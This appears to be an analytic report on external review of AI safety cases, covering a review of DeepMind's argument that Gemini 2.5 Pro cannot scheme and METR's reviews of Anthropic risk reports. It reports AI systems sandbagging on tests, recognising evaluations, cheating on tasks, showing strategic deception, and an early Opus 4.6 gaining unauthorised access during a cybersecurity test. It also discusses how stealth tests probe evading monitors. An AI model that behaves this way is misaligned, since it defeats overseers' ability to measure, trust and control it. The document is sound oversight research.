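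Wilkinson considers a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra the best available study. It found good support for the view that the safety case rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing the case was the first time they had thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions about the effect on safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review's title refers to "perceived benefits and disadvantages", so most of this is evidence of what people in the industry believed. They were well placed to notice whether their own company had found new hazards, but they could not observe whether its chance of a disaster had fallen.

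Wilkinson is not neutral either, because he helped build the system he defends and then became a safety consultant. But part of his argument does not depend on accident statistics. Leveson had compared the offshore industry with American nuclear submarines, which have a strong safety record under detailed fixed rules. Wilkinson objects that a single organisation runs the submarine fleet, which has only a few similar classes, whereas offshore installations differ widely in design and belong to many companies, so no central authority could write good detailed rules for all of them. Fixed rules also face Leveson's own objection that it is difficult to prove anything safe, because they imply that whoever follows them will be safe. Frontier AI, like the submarine fleet, involves few organisations, but its designs change faster than those of oil platforms, which also counts against fixed rules.

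An industry can learn whether its checks work before a disaster happens. Offshore regulators count oil and gas leaks, which are much more common than explosions and precede many of them. An AI regulator could similarly count the times a model gets out of its sandbox, the serious alerts that nobody answers in time, and the differences that inspectors find between a safety case and the system in use. These counts would accumulate within a few years, but they would be useful only if developers reported them honestly or inspectors collected them, because a company that reports few incidents may be looking for them less carefully.

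## What reviewers can find with little access to the developer

An outside reviewer of an AI safety case may have only the documents that the developer has published, whereas an offshore inspector can board the platform and test a valve. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe how a team of six studied how much such a reviewer can find. The team reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for scheming. Each member spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

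DeepMind explained what it meant by its top-level claim before the project began, and could comment on a draft near the end. For everything else, the team relied on DeepMind's May 2025 paper, safety framework and model card (a short public description of the model). The steps they list do not include running tests on Gemini, although DeepMind had published its tests. So the team could check the argument's logic and look for gaps in the evidence, but they would not have noticed a false test score.

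### How DeepMind argued that Gemini could not scheme

DeepMind did not try to prove that Gemini's goals were good. It argued that even a misaligned Gemini, one with bad goals, could not do severe harm while the company used it internally, because scheming, or covertly pursuing such goals, takes two abilities. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, such as a file that limits what it may do. Stealth is its ability to get past the people and software that oversee it. The argument has two premises:

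1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

For the first premise, DeepMind considered three ways a model could seriously damage the company from inside: sabotaging code, sabotaging research and steering staff towards bad decisions. It set the bar for stealth by comparing the model with employees. Oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

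For the second premise, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of each. In the stealth test, the model plays a customer support agent that can work faster by breaking the rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks and penalises violations. To score well, the model has to work out when it can break the rules without being caught. In the awareness test, a setting limits how much text the model can produce at a time, and the model must identify the limit and change the setting to finish its task.

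If the first premise is true, and a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, DeepMind has to show only that Gemini lacks one of them. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that Gemini lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two are independent. The reader can then be 96% confident that it lacks at least one. But if either ability alone were enough to cause severe harm, Gemini would have to lack both, and the reader's confidence would be only 64%. Barrett and colleagues argue that either might be enough, because a stealthy model without situational awareness could find what it needs in its instructions, and an aware model without stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. The 96% figure also assumes that the two sets of tests would not both be wrong for the same reason, as they would be if Gemini recognised them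 as tests and deliberately underperformed.

### Assurance 2.0 as a review method

Authors who follow Assurance 2.0 aim at "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A reviewer can apply the same standard by searching for such doubts. The team worked as follows:

1. Each member read the case alone and wrote down doubts before hearing anyone else's.
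2. They examined the scope: which decision the case supported, which system it covered, where people would use that system and for how long the case would hold.
3. They drew their own model of the system and brainstormed routes to severe harm.
4. They looked for defeaters of every claim and every step. Two members took one branch of the argument each and then criticised each other's work.
5. They judged how strongly the evidence supported each claim.
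6. They developed three counter-cases, which argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion.

The published list marks ten of its 20 defeaters as doubts that DeepMind had already noted, so the other ten are a better measure of what outsiders added. But DeepMind had not answered the doubts it noted. It expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

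The team may not have needed four person-months to reach this result. Their pooled notes from the first reading already contained many of the later findings, and members with more experience of AI testing and safety assurance had spotted more of them. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable for their own thinking but its outputs "not directly useful". With closer contact with DeepMind, the team could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before spending more time on it.

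### Whether severe harm takes expert stealth

Barrett and colleagues used two accidents to challenge the first premise. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one change made through a privileged channel got past the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

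DeepMind's argument, however, concerns deliberate harm. An engineer who makes an honest mistake has nothing to conceal, while a saboteur has to find a damaging change, get it past colleagues who may ask about it and avoid suspicion afterwards. The accidents therefore do not prove that sabotage is easy, but they contradict a claim in DeepMind's diagram that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. They also make it plausible that one act of sabotage disguised as a mistake would not require expert stealth. A long campaign would be harder, because each further "mistake" would attract attention.

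Knight Capital is a weak example even by the team's own standard. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the team set a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight lost less than $500 million. An appendix briefly mentions a closer parallel, the French bank Société Générale, where a trader deliberately hid his positions, but the team did not examine how much stealth he needed.

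Their criticism of DeepMind's evidence is stronger. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim about human oversight, but the team found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph comparing models with employees. The comparison works only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, if companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as staff, and if models resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight. DeepMind itself listed reasons to doubt the last two. A model works faster than a person, has more opportunities to do harm and may write more code than anyone can check, and a company can save money by watching it less. In DeepMind's test of decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

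The claim about situational awareness was also weakly supported. DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus. Cotra's work supports the view that deliberate scheming requires some awareness but does not specify how much. The work by Ngo and colleagues includes alignment failures that require no such awareness.

### What the tests support

To weigh the test results, the team asked whether they would be more likely if a claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and a model without stealth would fail a test 90% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail it 30% of the time, a failure raises the reader's confidence that the model lacks stealth to 75%. If a stealthy model would fail 70% of the time, perhaps because the test is too narrow, a failure raises it to only 56%. The team considered such figures too subjective to publish for Gemini and gave their judgements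 in words:

| Claim | Support in the stealth tests | Support in the awareness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters. | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro performs poorly on them. | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability in real use. | Weak | Weak |

DeepMind's conclusion depends on the last row. Only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support. One required the model to hide evidence of its actions, and the other required it to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. A model might fail the customer support test just because it plans badly.

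Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on Gemini noticing that a configuration file needed changing, so the team counted only about three distinct tests. If each independent failure doubled the odds that Gemini lacks awareness, eleven failures would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to 99.95%, but three would raise it only to 89%.

The tests also examined the model largely on its own. In use, Gemini might have tools, stored memories and detailed instructions, any of which could give it information about its situation that it would not have worked out alone. Software that chains many steps together could combine actions that each look harmless into a harmful sequence, so the model would need less stealth.

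One counter-case raises the problem of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A model with even modest awareness could deliberately fail tests designed to detect awareness, and would have an incentive to do so. Gemini's failures on these tests are therefore good evidence only if we already assume that it was not aware enough to sandbag. DeepMind acknowledged this weakness but gave no argument for setting it aside.

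According to the same counter-case, black-box tests, which measure only a system's behaviour, cannot establish the failure rates of about one in a billion that safety engineers typically require where severe harm is possible. Establishing a rate that low would take about 4.6 billion failure-free tests, by the same rule that gave 4,603 for a rate of one in 1,000. But DeepMind claimed in its summary only that Gemini was "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, so the comparison mostly shows how far AI testing is from the practice of older industries.

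The other two counter-cases concern evidence that DeepMind did not provide. One is that DeepMind described human oversight too vaguely for anyone to assess. The other is that test scores are not enough without evidence about the organisation, such as how it controls changes between model versions and whether anyone has checked the testing software.

In its first notes, the team also observed that DeepMind's case covers what Gemini can do but not what it tends to do, though nobody later developed this point. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* provides some evidence on those tendencies. In simulated scenarios, Gemini models misbehaved about 2–3% of the time, and up to 8% when the automated auditor was set up to provoke them. Scheming-related reasoning was notably more common in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. These rates come from artificial situations, and the models sometimes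 recognised that they were being tested, which usually made them act more safely.

### A research paper or a basis for release

Barrett and colleagues judged DeepMind's paper as if the company had used it to justify deploying the model, but they could not establish whether it had. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the safety case, but the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its capability levels for misalignment as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". If DeepMind meant the paper as research, it is unfair to fault the paper for lacking a hazard log or a figure for the remaining risk. The objections to the oversight premise and the overlapping tests would apply either way.

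The reviewers had their own biases. They set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, which counters the authors' confirmation bias but can produce the opposite one. By their standard, a finished safety case has no unanswered defeaters, and they accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field. Most AI safety cases would fail by that standard, so the individual findings are more useful than the verdict for judging Gemini. Robin Bloomfield, who helped devise the Assurance 2.0 method, took part in the review that found it valuable. No second team reviewed the same case without the method, so there is no comparison to test its value.

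The review does not record what DeepMind said about the draft, but Google's later documents show how the company used the argument. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google repeated both requirements for severe harm and reported that the model had solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. It still set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts used the inability argument to discount this worrying result, concluding that it was very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness.

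The argument gained a more formal role in April 2026, when version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) combined stealth and situational awareness into one "tracked capability level". When a model reaches this level, Google periodically assesses the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from internal use. A model that reaches none of the framework's levels counts as an acceptable risk. If Google uses tests like these to place a model below the level, it is fair to hold the tests to the standard of a deployment decision.

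The new version also defines stealth as the ability to get round "basic oversight mechanisms", which sounds like a lower threshold than matching the most skilled humans. But the new version requires a full safety case only at the higher "critical" levels. Google published this version ten days before the date on the review's preprint, so it is poor evidence of how DeepMind would answer the published criticisms.

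### What the team could not judge

Four gaps in the published material limited the review:

| What was missing | Why the team needed it | What they did instead |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the system | "The AI model" could mean Gemini alone or Gemini with its tools, memory and monitors. | They drew a model with eleven components. DeepMind's tests covered one. |
| The deployment setting | "Internal deployment" could mean DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. | They considered both. |
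| A hazard analysis | They could not tell whether DeepMind had looked for routes to harm that do not involve scheming. | They brainstormed routes and worked out four. |
| An estimate of the remaining risk | They could not tell whether the unanswered doubts were small enough to accept. | They gave no estimate. |

In one of the team's own routes to harm, an employee gives a coding agent too much access. The agent makes a change that looks sound, a reviewer approves it, and Google's cloud customers suffer a major outage. The agent would need neither stealth nor situational awareness, so Gemini could fail every one of DeepMind's tests for these abilities and still contribute to such an accident. The route is easy to follow, but the team's judgement that it is "moderately plausible" comes from discussion among six people and has little more evidence behind it than the threat modelling they criticised.

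The team said that the missing documents might exist inside the company. A reader of the published case cannot tell whether DeepMind kept a hazard analysis confidential or nobody carried one out. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer say when it is withholding evidence, explain what that evidence contributes and show it to trusted reviewers in confidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has had closer contact of this kind with Anthropic when reviewing its risk reports.

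Reviewers who rely on publications also depend on when the developer releases them. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) says that a longer report on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in late June 2025, months after the full version of the model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model. For a later Gemini model, the blog post *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticizes Google for giving only a quick summary of its safety tests. Google reported gains on the machine learning research and misalignment tests and said that the model was too inconsistent to qualify, but gave no details. Reviewers could not repeat Google's analysis of the tests from that summary.

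### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A reviewer who can also examine the model can settle some questions that documents leave open. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the model. The last column applies them to the chatbot M.

| Access | What the reviewer can do | What becomes less likely if M still shows no dangerous ability |
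|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought, M's written reasoning | That M readily shows the ability in situations like those tested |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability M gave to each possible next word | That M came close to succeeding and the reviewer missed it by chance |
| White-box | Also examine all of M's internal activity and retrain M | That a little extra training, or suppressing M's recognition of tests, would bring the ability out |

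If M breaks into a simulated network, it has the ability to do so, whatever the reviewer's level of access. A failure is harder to interpret. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail 100 attempts in a row about 37% of the time, so a black-box reviewer who sees M fail 100 times cannot safely conclude that it never succeeds. With grey-box access, the reviewer could check how close M came to choosing the right step. With white-box access, the reviewer could train M briefly on similar tasks and try again. If M still failed, sandbagging would be a less likely explanation, though the reviewer might have trained M badly.

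Black-box access varies in quality. If a reviewer has only the commercial version, safeguards may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent the reviewer from making enough attempts. A developer can instead give reviewers pre-release access to a version that does not refuse requests.

Charnock and colleagues treat information and time as separate from access to the model. For example, the testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably too little time to examine a whole safety argument. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case had three months but only published information.

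Deeper access also carries risks for the developer. The probabilities a model gives to its words can reveal its size and design, and a reviewer who learns how to get past its safeguards could leak the method. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks by letting reviewers run analyses through a controlled interface instead of handing over the model.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives figures on what black-box tests can miss. In a project with OpenAI, researchers edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who only observed o3 could therefore have recorded little more than half the rate found after the passages were removed.

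Reviewers also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found that its model Mythos Preview mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while its internal activity showed unspoken signs of the same recognition 6.5% of the time.

Apollo Research tests models for developers and would benefit from the access it recommends. The figures come from the developers' own work or a joint project. Methods for reading a model's internal activity can also be wrong. After a clean result, hidden ability is therefore less likely if reviewers had white-box access, but it is still possible.

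In the report on Gemini 3 Pro, an early version of the model scored much lower than the Gemini 2.5 models on one stealth test, called Oversight Pattern, although it performed about the same on most of the other tests. It may have been worse at the task, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, and readers of the report cannot tell which. To help find out, a reviewer with white-box access could suppress the model's internal signs of recognising a test, run the test again and see whether the score rose.

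## External reviews with access to confidential evidence

The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the missing documents existed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has had more access at Anthropic, which has shown it confidential versions of several risk reports and answered its questions about most of them. METR published five reviews in just over a year, so readers can follow how its confidence changed as Anthropic's models became more capable.

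| METR's review | What Anthropic claimed | What METR could use |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible. | The full report, an internal review, written and spoken answers, one staff interview |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible. | The full report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
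| 8 May 2026 | Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development is very low. | The report, further confidential material, some information from an earlier review |
| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low. | Anthropic's internal version of the report and nothing else |
| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research and development is low. | A private version of the report, extensive internal data, staff interviews |

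### When Anthropic seeks an outside review

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the subject of the first review, as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. They published it with two reviews, one by Anthropic's own staff and one by METR.

Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports a weaker promise on outside review, which is that the company will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public reviews. He considers nothing in the policy a real commitment, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

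The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects part of Anthropic's board, may also request an external review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August 2026 report and says it should at least do so next time. METR still reviewed two sections of that report by arrangement with Anthropic. On thezvi's reading of the policy, Anthropic could skip external review when it expects an unfavorable finding, whereas an offshore operator cannot skip its independent verifier for that reason.

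### The October 2025 review, step by step

By sabotage risk, Anthropic meant the risk that a misaligned model, acting on its own, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine routes to such an outcome, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning the training data of future models. It also made three general claims about Opus 4:

- The model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
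- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the two organisations worked:

1. On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft, with the cuts it planned to make before publication. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.
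2. Anthropic shared a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.
3. METR sent an assurance checklist. This was a list of assumptions on which its judgement would depend, and Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why.
4. METR asked for more detail in five areas, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring software and whether any employee had reported a problem.
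5. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the checklist answers. Anthropic invited volunteers, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. It had completed one interview by the time of publication.
6. METR judged the redactions.
7. Anthropic read METR's review before publication, as their confidentiality agreement required. It made no changes. The two sides had an informal understanding that this check was there to prevent leaks and not to approve METR's conclusions.

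METR learned from the insiders' review which weaknesses Anthropic's staff had already found. This could save effort, but reading these criticisms early may also draw an outsider towards the same questions. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case tried to avoid influencing each other this way by writing down their first doubts alone.

Like back-checks, the interviews were meant to compare the company's answers with what individual employees believed. METR noticed no substantial inconsistency, but one interview is weak evidence. If one employee in five knew something that contradicted the answers, there would be an 80% chance that a single interviewee picked at random didn't know it, but only an 11% chance that none of ten did. Anthropic also reported that no employee had complained of a breach of its policy related to sabotage. The survey of Boeing's authorised representatives suggests that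 a lack of complaints is reassuring only if staff feel safe to make them.

METR checked the redactions by comparing the full text with the public version. It assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were fair, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them were relevant to METR's own disagreements. It found that the redactions were small, marked where they occurred, and justified by the danger of misuse or by commercial sensitivity.

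The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment concerned how far Opus 4 exceeded an earlier model and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR recommended a public summary, and Anthropic then described the kind of evidence it had shared but did not publish the figures. Readers of the final report therefore know that this evidence exists and which claims depend on it.

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one made a claim meaningfully less certain without changing the conclusion, and a critical one would probably have overturned it. An earlier version of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version has 9 and 3. Some of the published issues were new, so more than 11 of the earlier ones must have disappeared.

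Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's objections, so the public received a better document. But a reader of the two final texts cannot tell which objections Anthropic answered with new evidence and which it answered by rewording a sentence. The reader also cannot tell how good the report was before METR saw it, which matters for judging any later report published without external review.

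METR agreed that the risk was low. It disagreed mainly with the claim about hidden reasoning, because it thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. A model might learn to avoid mentioning a bad motive without ever working out in writing that it should, and it might likewise recognise a test without writing that it had. METR still considered serious hidden misalignment unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited, though the second reason would be weaker for a more capable model.

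### The checklist answer that Anthropic corrected

People and monitoring software read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Finding none is good evidence only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out. When a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing about it.

METR's checklist therefore included the assumption that Opus 4 had not received negative rewards for written reasoning about scheming, deception or similar behaviour. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the risk report. It later published information about such pressures on Opus 4 and two newer models.

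A hypothetical example shows how much the answer could matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has hidden bad goals, and a model without such goals always writes innocent reasoning. If a model with bad goals would write innocent reasoning 20% of the time, transcripts containing only innocent reasoning lower the reader's estimate to about 2%. If training pressure has raised that 20% to 60%, the same transcripts lower the estimate only to about 6%, nearly three times as high.

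METR does not explain how the first answer came about, but Anthropic's later conduct suggests a mistake more than concealment. Correcting it took someone who knew that the whole reading of the transcripts depended on this assumption and who asked for the details behind a reassuring answer. Nobody could have found the error by reading the published report carefully. Even METR relied on Anthropic's staff to do the search that found it.

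Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar case from the same year. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered a set that its own search for security incidents had missed. In both cases an outsider's request made the company look again at its own records. Internal reviewers could make the same requests, but their colleagues may find those easier to postpone.

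METR asked for more detail in only five areas, and one of them led to this correction, so the answers it did not pursue may also contain mistakes. METR presumably chose those five areas because it had doubts about them or because they mattered most. The share of mistaken answers elsewhere on the checklist is therefore probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The Anthropic case suggests that a developer's first answers deserve less confidence than answers that have held up under further questioning.

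METR asked Anthropic to make the document accessible to its employees, so that any of them could notice a false answer. The public has only the list of assumptions, because METR could not publish the answers or even state which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. An outsider who wants to rely on the checklist therefore has to trust METR's reading of it.

### Agreement in March 2026, with doubts about the argument

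METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers a similar report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic now relied on four claims, and METR's judgements of them were less uniform than its overall verdict:

| Anthropic's claim | METR's judgement |
|---|---|
| Its training practices are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent bad goals. | Agree |
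| Its alignment assessment, a broad set of tests and monitoring, found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment. | Uncertain |
| Limits on the model's abilities, together with security and monitoring, make ambitious harm very difficult for it. | Agree, with significant issues |

The uncertainty about the third claim also weakens the second. If Opus 4.6 could hide its goals from the assessment, the assessment could find no problems even if the model had bad goals. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how it affected the model's behaviour.

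The assessment had also missed some lesser misconduct. When METR tested how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did. The increase is uncertain because the two sets of runs had different set-ups and METR checked them differently. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR did not regard cheating as a sign of a coherent hidden plan, but it reasoned that if the assessment had missed these behaviours, it might also have missed others, including worse ones.

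METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. None of them believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, though, three had answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

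The follow-up may have cleared up a misunderstanding of the question, or the five may have felt pressure to agree. METR could not tell which, because Anthropic did not describe the follow-up in enough detail. Either way, "none of 16" leaves out that almost a third of participants first gave the answer the company would have found worrying. METR recommended replacing the survey with stricter tests, which it thought were still possible to build.

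Private correspondence with Anthropic increased some of METR's concerns and reduced others. METR was unsure whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power, and Anthropic described the results of scans it had run on them. The main scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor because humans had done some checking of those.

Anthropic also admitted methodological problems in an experiment that tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model probably performed worse than the published result. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. An outsider who saw only the published score would have worried too much about this ability and placed too much trust in the other experiments.

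METR published reviews of two versions of the report, the first from 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. The revision had removed two significant and six minor issues. This time METR listed them, so readers could see which objections Anthropic had answered. METR (2026) reviewed the text before it was public and promised an updated review if the public version differed in ways that affected its opinion. A similar arrangement could have helped the FAA when Boeing redesigned MCAS after describing it to the agency.

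### What METR's agreement was worth

METR was more confident in its conclusion because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations". This evidence is separate from Anthropic's argument, and its strength depends on which danger the reader is concerned about.

Public use is fairly good evidence about the model's abilities, because many people had tried to get the most out of Opus 4.6 and some of them would probably have noticed and announced a startling new skill. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters. If a model caused a major incident once a week on average, the chance of four weeks without one would be about 2%. If it caused one a year, the chance would be about 93%, so four weeks without an incident would be almost no evidence about a risk of that size. A model with hidden bad goals might also behave well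 for weeks because it had no good opportunity to do otherwise.

Whether incidents are known also depends on whether someone looks for them. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic discovered this only in August. This happened in testing, so it does not contradict METR's remark about public use, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew of it in March.

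METR's agreement was thus a judgement about the model, not an endorsement of the safety argument. A customer deciding in March whether to keep using Opus 4.6 could reasonably give it some weight, since METR had seen confidential evidence and run its own tests. The agreement was much less useful to anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report. A developer must decide whether to release a new model before the public has used it for weeks, when only the argument is available.

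Anthropic could also have vetoed the publication of METR's March review, a power that could be used to suppress unfavourable reviews. But Anthropic let METR tell the public throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so readers would have noticed if the review never appeared. By Grossman's reasoning, they could then have assumed the worst, which gave Anthropic a reason not to use the veto. METR did rephrase one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and stated that none of its main conclusions depended on the removed detail.

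### A conclusion without adequate support

In May 2026 METR examined a different argument about the same model. Anthropic had claimed in its February risk report that Opus 4.6, and any less capable model, posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development in any field. The worry is that AI could speed up research, including AI research, so much that people can't adapt to the results in time.

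METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This does not mean that the risk was high, because a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. But anyone who had relied on the February report would have been relying on an inadequate argument.

METR again wrote two reviews, one of the report as it first received it and one that took account of expected revisions. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. That is sensible if they want to know how reliable Anthropic's reports are before an outsider helps correct them, but the revised report is the better guide to the risk itself.

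The May verdict also makes METR's earlier agreement somewhat more informative. Approval from a reviewer that would approve any report carries no information, and until May readers could not rule out that METR was such a reviewer, because it had accepted the conclusion both times despite disagreeing with many individual points. By finding an argument inadequate in May, METR showed that it would publish an unfavourable verdict about a developer whose cooperation it depended on, although it might still miss other bad arguments.

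### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

In its next risk report, which was 186 pages long, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its models now did so well on its best tests that the tests could no longer show the limits of their abilities. METR reviewed the sections on both risks, with very different levels of access for each.

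Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic checked it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes, apparently about this review, that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

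METR raised evaluation awareness in both sabotage reviews, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) now lists among the limitations of its own argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The same section contains a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the family of models under assessment. Claude may well spot errors of logic or fact, but its favourable opinion on whether it has hidden bad goals would be least reliable if it did have them, which is the possibility the assessment is meant to rule out.

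METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was part of a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR studied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered by Anthropic's report, those that existed on 15 July, had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

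Someone who read only the public report could hardly have reached that last finding, because it required comparing the report with the company's internal data, as an oil platform inspector checks the valves against the accepted safety case. The two autumn reviews covered different sections, so they are not a controlled comparison of light and deep access. But the misalignment reviewers could not have discovered an understatement of this kind, because they had only the internal report.

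METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the uncertainty range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and METR attributed most of the increase to AI itself. In August, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

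The two figures use different baselines, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. METR compared the present pace with an earlier one, while Anthropic compared its research pace with that of an imagined company without AI help. If the pace has doubled and 60% of the increase comes from AI, AI accounts for a rise from 1 to 1.6, which is below 2. The evidence that the public report understated the acceleration must therefore come mainly from the internal data.

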